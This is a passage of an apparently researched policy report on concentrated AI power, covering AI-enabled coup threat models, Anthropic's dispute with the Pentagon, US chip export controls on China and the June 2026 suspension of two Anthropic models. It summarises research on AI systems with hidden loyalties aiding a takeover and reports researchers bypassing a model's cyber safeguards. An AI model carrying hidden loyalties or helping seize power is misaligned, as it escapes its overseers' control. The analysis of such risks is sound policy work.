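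The third route is exclusive access to the best models. A small group could use them for strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design while everyone else had weaker ones. The group might gain power for months by apparently legal means before it needed to break any law. A version of this advantage already exists, since Anthropic and OpenAI give some models only to selected users and are withholding cryptographic weaknesses they have found. Neither practice is evidence of a plot, and companies have good reasons not to publish such weaknesses.

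The argument depends on AI that can replace most of the people a coup requires, including those who would do the fighting. Today's models are much better at hacking and writing software than at policing a city. The paper therefore warns about systems that may come soon, and calls for safeguards before they arrive. It recommends that AI companies train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders audit those models for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities with several independent bodies. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

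This advice conflicts with the case for fewer developers. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a winner that builds a reliable AI and uses it to take over the country counts as a success, and the only harm included is the rivals' disappointment at losing. If accidents are the main danger, there is a reason to prefer two careful developers to ten, but if hidden loyalties are the main danger, two may be too few, because hardly anyone else would have models good enough to detect or resist a takeover plot.

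This argument applies to governments as well as companies, because heads of state and generals could use most of these methods and already command armies.

### Governments that give orders

When governments have chosen to confront technology companies, they have usually won. In 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock market debut of Ant Group, a payments company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized them in a speech. Bremmer says Beijing has had total control of its technology sector since that crackdown.

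The American record is more mixed. Musk spent nearly $300 million to help elect Donald Trump and other Republicans in 2024, then gained great influence over federal agencies, which Bremmer called a "leveraged buyout" of the government. Bremmer also warned that the alliance might fray, and within weeks it did. Musk left his government role, and in June 2025 Trump threatened to cancel his companies' contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, but withdrew the threat within hours. His political influence had depended on Trump's favor, but the government could not as easily end its reliance on his rockets.

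### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about whether AI companies or governments are in control comes from Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

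That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions and kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat the company as essential and compel it to comply. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then barred defense contractors from any business with Anthropic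 and wrote that American troops would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026). Anthropic was the first American company to receive the designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different conclusions. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. According to her order, the government's entire justification was a four-page memorandum, most of which relied on the premise that Anthropic has a backdoor into deployed models, which it does not. The Pentagon also kept negotiating with Anthropic after naming it a risk,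 which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

The appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 on September 25 to uphold the designation under the other law. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not count "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk.

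The majority's concern has some basis. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic fixed the problem, and the military used a different version. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the May hearing that the model was unpredictable. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Unpredictability is a reason to be careful with all such models, and does not explain why the Pentagon singled out one supplier.

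On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work stands. In April, after earlier rulings that split the same way, MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that other agencies could keep using Claude and defense contractors could use it outside their Pentagon work. That is probably still roughly true.

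### Can a company check the state?

Some people see large private firms as a safeguard against governments. A ministry's own programmers must follow orders, but an independent supplier can refuse, go public or sue. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's argument strengthens this view, because if AI replaces the soldiers who might disobey an illegal order, the AI's supplier may be one of the few parties left who can refuse.

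Anthropic's refusal did little to limit what the military can do. Its restrictions existed only in a contract, and it had no technical means to enforce them or to see how the Pentagon used Claude. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A supplier's refusal stops a government only if no other capable supplier will replace it.

The refusal worked better as a check on how the government treats its critics. It produced a public record and a ruling that officials had broken the law, and it drew support from 149 former judges and from employees of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic could afford to refuse. It told the court it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but investors valued it at $965 billion in May. A startup with one large government customer would probably have given in. Law360's *Anthropic Urges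 DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's warning that the appeals ruling exposes other companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

The America First Policy Institute was the only group to file a brief for the government in the appeal. In its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Joel Thayer says that a company cannot embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Unlike government officials, Anthropic's executives do not answer to voters. Bremmer makes much the same complaint about Musk and Crimea, so anyone who objects to Musk's refusal but applauds Anthropic's needs to explain the difference.

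Anthropic stated its limits in advance, in a contract that the Pentagon had accepted, and the Pentagon could use other suppliers. Ukraine, by contrast, discovered Starlink's limit in the middle of a military operation and had no substitute. Thayer is right that elected governments should decide how to fight, and Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. That freedom already protects the Pentagon from a veto by a private company, so it did not need to punish Anthropic as well.

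### Who gets the newest models

Until mid-2026, developers chose who could use their most powerful models before general release. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing, a program for cybersecurity partners, and OpenAI through a similar program called Daybreak. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the White House had begun making that choice. One source said the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future rollouts. Officials would also use Gold Eagle, a new White House clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, to decide which companies got new models.

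A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The official said that all testing and meetings are voluntary and that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

CNBC relied on anonymous sources, so the details are uncertain. But OpenAI said in June that it was limiting new models to trusted partners at the government's request. An order that took two Anthropic models offline the same month showed what could happen to a company that resisted, so a request from the same government is only formally voluntary. Most likely, the White House has no standing legal power to approve each user but has enough leverage to get its way when it cares.

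Anthropic's conduct fits that reading. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the company had reportedly resisted requests to withdraw one of the models voluntarily. After the government lifted the restrictions, Anthropic promised to let federal agencies test future models before release. It was also preparing to go public, and investors would not welcome the risk of another shutdown. Anthropic had held out against the Pentagon in February, but by July it was cooperating more closely with the government.

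If the report is accurate, the change also affects the danger of exclusive access, because a few officials would choose the users instead of a few executives. There is no sign that courts or Congress would have a larger role. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wanted several independent bodies to have the best capabilities. A White House list could achieve that only if it included institutions able to oppose the White House.

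### Two parties to trust

When a foreign government relies on an American provider, either the company or Washington can stop the service, so neither can guarantee it alone. Microsoft can promise continuity, but the International Criminal Court's prosecutor still lost his email account because of US sanctions. Even if Washington assures an ally that it will never order a cut-off, the company may end the service because it decides that the ally's army or police have broken its terms.

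If the company would cut off the customer in a given year with probability c, and the government would order it to with probability g, the combined risk is

p = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − g)

If c is 3 percent and g is 4 percent, the combined risk is 1 − 0.97 × 0.96, or about 6.9 percent. A country that should build its own supply once the risk passes 6 percent, like state B in the earlier example, could accept either risk alone but not both. The formula treats the two decisions as independent. A company that drops customers to please Washington would raise the risk further, while one that fights orders in court would lower it a little.

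States and companies can also protect each other. Bremmer observes that foreign governments hesitate to regulate American technology companies because Washington might retaliate, which leaves the firms "shielded by the state but not accountable to it". A European regulator that fines a cloud provider may therefore set off a trade dispute with the United States.

In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance covered only Americans, and its terms allowed the military to analyze foreign intelligence. The limit would not have protected a ministry in Paris or Delhi, although in principle a company that refuses to help its government spy protects foreigners as well as citizens.

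## Do chip controls hold rivals back or push them to independence?

The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since October 2022, so China is the best test of what a long cut-off does to a rival. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues the rules, said they should limit China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. Supporters of the controls point out that Chinese developers are short of compute. Critics reply that the controls are speeding up the growth of China's own chip industry. Both could be right, since China could be short of compute today and still be supplying its own in ten years.

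### From the A100 to the H200

Most of the rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP). It is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

| Date | Measure | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First China-wide chip controls | TPP of 4,800 or more, and 600 gigabytes a second between chips |
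| October 2023 | Wider chip controls | TPP of 4,800 or more, or less in a densely built chip |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Memory that AI chips need |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Caps on most countries' total compute |
| April 2025 | License requirement for the H20, eased in July | Memory and connection speed |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licenses for the H200 | TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second |
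| November 2026 | Controls on remote access | More than 12 million TPP for customers based in China and some other countries |

The 2022 rule covered the A100, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, and the new H100. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as an H100 but exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes a second, below the rule's limit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

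BIS then dropped the connection test, effective November 2023, but kept the China-wide license requirement (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). It also began to count performance density, or TPP divided by the chip's area, so that buyers could not get the same power from many small chips. At the density of Nvidia's designs, a second tier of restrictions began at a TPP of 2,400, just above the 2,368 of Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20.

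In December 2024 BIS turned to the parts China needs to make its own AI chips, placing new controls on high-bandwidth memory. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the controls aimed to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry.

The AI Diffusion Rule followed a month later. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) exempted 18 close allies and allowed most other countries about 790 million TPP each (roughly 50,000 H100s) through 2027. It also restricted exports of the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. BIS announced that month that it would not enforce it.

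The Trump administration changed direction twice on chips for China in 2025. It stopped sales of the H20 in April and agreed to resume them in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip with the same TPP as the H100. The January rule from BIS (2026) put this into effect by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Its TPP limit of 21,000 was more than four times the 2022 threshold for requiring a license, although Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips still exceeded it.

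Ten months later the government tightened the controls again. Chinese buyers and Nvidia had to plan around rules that could change within months, and not always in response to anything China had done.

### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could usually rent one abroad, because BIS did not treat rented computing as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces that position to a 2009 opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

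BIS's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), regulates the chips rather than their rental. A supplier needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center that provides a large amount of compute to a company that is headquartered in a restricted country or has an ultimate parent headquartered in one. The restricted countries are Macau and those under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A data center that already has the chips needs a license if it starts to serve such a customer.

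A large amount means more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s or H200s. That limit is low compared with the tens of thousands of chips that frontier developers use to train their models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS counts linked data centers together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading one customer over several sites. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

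The US rule on AI chips covers data centers "wherever located" and depends on where the customer is headquartered. A data center in Norway would need a license to rent 1,000 H100s to a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company, but not to a Norwegian bank. Press accounts differ on which location matters. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, wrote that the restrictions cover data centers in countries under US arms embargoes, which contradicts the text of the rule.

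The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, when the government published it in the Federal Register. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that it took effect immediately on November 16, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) put the date 90 days later. The 90 days are a grace period for data centers that were already serving restricted customers, which have until about February 17, 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions".

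The rule probably still leaves a gap, because it applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, and so does not seem to cover chips that never leave the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, thought Chinese companies were probably renting some of those chips too, but expected them to prefer chips in other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

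The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not BIS itself, according to BIS's announcement (BIS, 2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen before. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly criticized the Commerce Department for acting too slowly against Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China.

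### Five countries that now need licenses

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. BIS describes these countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier files the required reports.

Amazon can fill a data center in Malaysia with chips without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for US approval. The exemption makes sense for preventing smuggling, because the US government can inspect and punish American companies more easily. But it also gives the hyperscalers an advantage over local cloud companies in five countries, so a measure aimed at China may increase concentration elsewhere.

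The rule includes penalties for governments as well as companies. The Commerce Department said it would watch for countries that "tolerate evasion", and that it might restrict imports from them, require more licenses, or downgrade their status under US export law. The five countries have no dispute with Washington comparable to China's, so their response will be a better test of whether concentration causes distrust. It is too early to know how they will respond.

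Other countries have also gained easier access to chips. In July 2026 the Trump administration loosened its controls on the United Arab Emirates, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report. Neither decision is much of a guide to how the next administration will treat the same countries.

### How short China is of compute

By most estimates, China has between 5 and 10 percent of the world's AI compute, far below its share of the world economy, about 17 percent. China's own chipmakers have not filled the gap, though the low share does not prove that the controls caused it.

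David Feith, a former Trump administration official, told Congress in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best. He said Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lagged Nvidia's H100 from 2022. He cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors strict controls, that Huawei's 2026 production would equal the computing power of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips. American production would equal 6.89 million B300s, making Huawei's output 1 to 2 percent of America's.

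This estimate broadly agrees with Epoch AI's finding that Huawei made about 6 percent of the AI chips sold in 2025. If each Huawei chip has between a fifth and an eighth of the computing power of an Nvidia chip, 6 percent of the chips would provide only about 1 percent of the total computing power.

Memory is part of Huawei's problem. The controls of December 2024 stopped most imports of high-bandwidth memory, so Huawei designed its own for the 950PR. According to specifications Huawei published in September 2025, that memory moves 1.6 terabytes a second, a third of the H200's rate. Fast memory matters most for running a trained model, because the chip must reread the model's parameters for each new piece of text.

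Chinese developers also say they lack chips. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the November rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for his company's next models (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). Lau had little to gain by telling shareholders that his models would be late, though executives sometimes blame regulators for their own delays.

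The researcher Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese AI companies, especially startups, lacked capital as well as chips. Chan compared Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent on AI in 2025 alone. If Washington removed every control, China would buy many more chips but still have much less compute than the United States.

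### Why the gap between models is small

China's best models are only several months behind America's, according to Kyle Chan. How can the gap be so small if the United States has about seven times as much compute?

Chinese developers can learn from published research without repeating all the experiments behind it. They have also put more effort into getting good results from fewer chips, and American developers accuse some of them of training on the outputs of American models. None of this requires many chips, and some of it works only because others have already built more advanced models. A developer that copies well can stay a few months behind the leader with a fraction of its compute.

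The gap between American and Chinese models is therefore a poor measure of whether the controls work, because without them it might have been zero or much the same. Critics who say DeepSeek's success shows the controls have failed overlook this, as do supporters who credit the controls with the whole American lead. A shortage of chips more directly affects how many experiments a developer can run and how many customers it can serve.

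Amodei hopes the controls will give the leader time to work on safety, and a gap of a few months is disappointing for that purpose. The difference in compute matters more if the aim is to limit how many AI agents China's armed forces and companies can run at once.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies also have smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that these make up about a third of the compute in China. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced a guilty plea in a smuggling case where a Texas company had helped export, or try to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

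Renting chips abroad was legal and probably mattered more for the best models. The Carnegie Endowment found that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seemed to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In October 2026 the Institute for Progress estimated that these rentals could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

How much would losing them delay China? If the rented third disappeared, the remaining compute would have to grow by half to replace it. At 2.6-fold annual growth, the recent rate for the world as a whole, that would take

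t = ln(1.5) / ln(2.6) ≈ 0.42 years, or about five months

The delay could be longer for frontier models, because companies have used the rented chips for their largest training runs. It could be shorter if BIS grants many licenses or if Chinese companies hide who the customer is.

Megaspeed shows how legal chip rental and illegal smuggling can overlap. The company rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, including some in Malaysia, to Chinese customers. US officials suspect that it also diverted chips to China, which would have been illegal. Johnson cites reports that Alice Huang, then a Megaspeed executive, had helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on November 12, 2026 over his relationship with her. US officials reportedly suspected her of spying for China, an allegation Beijing denies.

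ABC News reports that the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers sent through Singapore to Malaysia. The US criminal investigation was still open in November 2026.

Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. Reuters had reported in June that the department was also delaying action against DeepSeek, the memory maker ChangXin and more than 100 other companies for similar reasons. If these accounts are right, some of the leaks came from a political choice to enforce the rules less strictly, so those leaks are weak evidence of how well stricter enforcement would work.

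### Why the H200s did not arrive

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips. On July 14 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports had been "minimal". He also called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

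The American conditions explain part of the delay. Under the Federal Register notice (2026), exporters had to certify that the United States had enough of the chips and that making more for China would not use factory capacity needed for American customers. The buyer had to show it had adequate security procedures. An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, and a 25 percent tariff applied when they entered the United States on the way to China.

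Beijing was probably the larger obstacle. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), another Reuters report, said that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. Based on Epoch AI's figures, that many H200s would equal about 30 percent of the total compute in China at the end of 2025.

The figure of 600,000 may be too high. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China of the H200 and related chips for the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, so most of the chips in Hong Kong would have to be unsold stock or purchases from another period. The sales figure fits better with Reuters' report that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

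By the autumn, shipments were therefore no longer trivial, but they did not last. On November 17 interim chief executive Colette Kress, who had replaced Huang, said without giving a reason that Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips and had no plans to resume. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". After the Megaspeed scandal, Nvidia had good political reasons to stop, even though its licenses allowed it to continue.

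China had acted similarly with the H20. After Washington allowed sales again in July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over supposed security risks in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. China's leaders seem willing to accept less compute now to protect demand for domestic chips, but they have let the largest internet companies have some H200s.

American critics also doubted that the H200 sales made sense for the United States. CNAS (2026) pointed out that the H200 uses the same scarce manufacturing capacity as newer chips, so each one sold to China leaves less for American companies. Supporters of the sales argue that Chinese developers who keep using Nvidia's chips and software will have less reason to switch to Huawei's, though this works only if Beijing lets them buy enough Nvidia chips.

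### What China would have built anyway

China began trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. In 2014 it published a national plan for the industry and set up a state investment fund of nearly 140 billion yuan. A year later it released Made in China 2025, an industrial plan to make the country largely self-sufficient in important technologies. Under related targets, China was to produce 70 percent of its own chips by 2025. The government started a second chip fund of about 200 billion yuan in 2019. By then Huawei was already selling its own AI chips, which TSMC manufactured.

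The October 2022 controls cannot have caused any of this. A fair assessment should compare what China has done since then with what it would have done under the policies it already had. Those policies were themselves partly a response to Washington cutting off the telecom company ZTE in 2018 and restricting Huawei from 2019.

Chinese spending has risen since the controls began. In May 2024 the state set up a third fund of 344 billion yuan, about as large as the first two combined. Companies are spending more too. Alibaba's capital expenditure rose 60 percent in a year, to 50.5 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, though only part of that went on chips. In September its chief executive presented the Zhenwu V900, which he called the most powerful AI chip in China. Some of this growth would have happened without the controls, since companies everywhere spent more on AI after 2022.

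The change in demand is the best evidence that the controls have hastened independence. In May 2025, Jensen Huang blamed the controls for a fall in Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. He had a commercial reason to say so, but the explanation is plausible. Before 2022, Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to buy a slower Chinese chip and rewrite their software for it. Once they could no longer rely on Nvidia, they had to do that work, and domestic chipmakers gained large customers to test and pay for their products. State funding for factories can't easily create that kind of demand. Lau expects that all Chinese companies will eventually have to rely on domestic chips.

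The controls also make it harder for China to produce its own chips. It still cannot buy EUV machines or most high-bandwidth memory, and Chinese designers have little access to TSMC. Restrictions on finished chips push Chinese companies toward domestic suppliers, but the lack of machines and memory limits what those suppliers can make. The low estimates of Huawei's output suggest that the limits on production have outweighed that push so far.

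The United States could have kept selling chips to China while refusing to sell the machines that make them. China would have more compute today, and its companies would probably depend more on Nvidia. The H200 policy attempted something similar, but only after more than three years of restrictions, when Beijing had already decided not to rely on American chips. Its failure therefore doesn't show what would have happened if Washington had tried this in 2022.

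### How long independence might take

If American output of AI computing power is r times China's, and the two grow each year by factors of u and c, China catches up after

t = ln(r) / ln(c/u) years

On the higher estimate of Huawei's output, American output is about 50 times China's. If American output keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, about the recent rate for the world, China would take about 21 years to catch up by tripling its output each year, or about 8 by quadrupling it. At 2.5-fold growth or less, it would never catch up. These are not forecasts, because no industry could keep up such rates for that long. But if American growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year while China's output tripled each year, China would catch up in under six years.

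However, a cut-off would be much less effective once China could make enough chips for its armed forces and most important industries, even if it still made fewer than America. If a tenth of American output were enough, China would need to increase its output fivefold relative to America's. That would take about three and a half years if China's output quadrupled each year while America's grew 2.5-fold, or about nine years if China's only tripled.

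China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures after the November rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). China's strongest leverage is still its control of rare earths.

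## How allies responded when Washington cut off two AI models in June 2026

China's response to the chip controls is weak evidence of how concentration affects countries on good terms with Washington. On the evening of June 12, 2026, America's allies lost access to two of the world's strongest AI models because of a US Commerce Department order. The models stayed offline for just under 19 days. If concentration makes even allies distrustful, their governments should have become more suspicious of American suppliers afterward and spent more on alternatives.

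### From a warning to a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities. Amazon's chief executive reportedly took the finding to the government.

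Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, but did not explain the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

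The order required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model or giving access to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available. The company's statements contradict Stanciuc (2026), who wrote in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* that Anthropic switched the models off only outside the United States.

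### How serious was the weakness?

Lutnick wrote that the models could end up with military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, who had advised the White House on AI, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A senior official described the export controls to Politico as "a last resort after begging them for hours".

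Anthropic objected the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. It doubted that any developer could build perfect safeguards, and argued that if the government recalled every model with such a weakness, developers would have to stop releasing new ones. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law that set out a fair and transparent process.

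Anthropic later tested eight other models on the most serious result in Amazon's report, and all eight could reproduce it, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that test is right, a Chinese intelligence agency did not need Fable 5 for this task.

Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions, arguing that the models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good. To fix the problem, Anthropic eventually added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, which also suggests that the problem was narrow. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release.

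Officials still had some reason for caution on June 12. A credible company had reported a weakness in a model whose developer had warned about its hacking abilities, and officials had little time to find out the extent of the weakness. That could justify a short pause in access, but it is not obvious that the pause should have applied to every foreigner.

The cut-off had little to do with the allies. The US government was in a dispute with an American company that it had already tried to exclude from military work, and French and Japanese users lost the models as a result. A country cannot prevent this kind of cut-off by staying on good terms with Washington.

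### Is using a model an export?

Until June, the Commerce Department had treated remote use of computing as a service that needed no export license. Lutnick extended export controls to a model by writing to a single company, the same method the department had used for Nvidia's H20 chip. He also relied on the 2018 export control act's power over emerging technologies. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power before.

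Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on the legal basis for Lutnick's order. One regulation he cited concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied to foreigners everywhere. Ordinary use of Fable 5 probably also does not count as a "release" of technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, because users never see the trained parameters or source code.

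Export rules already exempt finished programs from the test for foreign nationals, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from them. By analogy, ordinary use of a model would not become a release just because a rival can use a large number of answers to train its own model, a practice called distillation, though the government could argue otherwise.

A legal technology company sued on June 23. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick to explain his authority and the technical evidence. In July, Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

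Doubts about the order's legality did little to protect allies, because Anthropic obeyed within hours and a court case would probably have taken much longer than 19 days. An ally reading the published rules in May would have concluded that its citizens could use an American chatbot without a license. It would now have to plan for the Commerce Department acting alone, based on a new interpretation of the law.

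### How access came back

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees. Bove reports that the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

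The United States lifted its export controls on both models on June 30. In return, Anthropic agreed to search its models for security risks and fix them, to work on standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious use, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also promised a significant amount of compute for government testing and research.

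| Period | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | General public | Selected security partners |
| June 12 to 26 | None | None |
| June 26 to 30 | None | Approved US organizations |
| From July 1 | General public worldwide | Approved US organizations, with other partners to follow |

For the first two weeks, American customers were no better off than foreign ones, so the episode is an imperfect test of how allies react when Washington favors its own citizens. American customers gained an advantage on June 26, when an American bank on the list could use Mythos 5 to look for security flaws in its software but a German bank could not.

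Allies may have lost less access than the headlines suggested. Before the order, 200 institutions in 15 countries had access to an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, according to *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by Dominican Republic Post. The order named only the two new models, so those institutions probably kept access to the older one.

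### What allied leaders said

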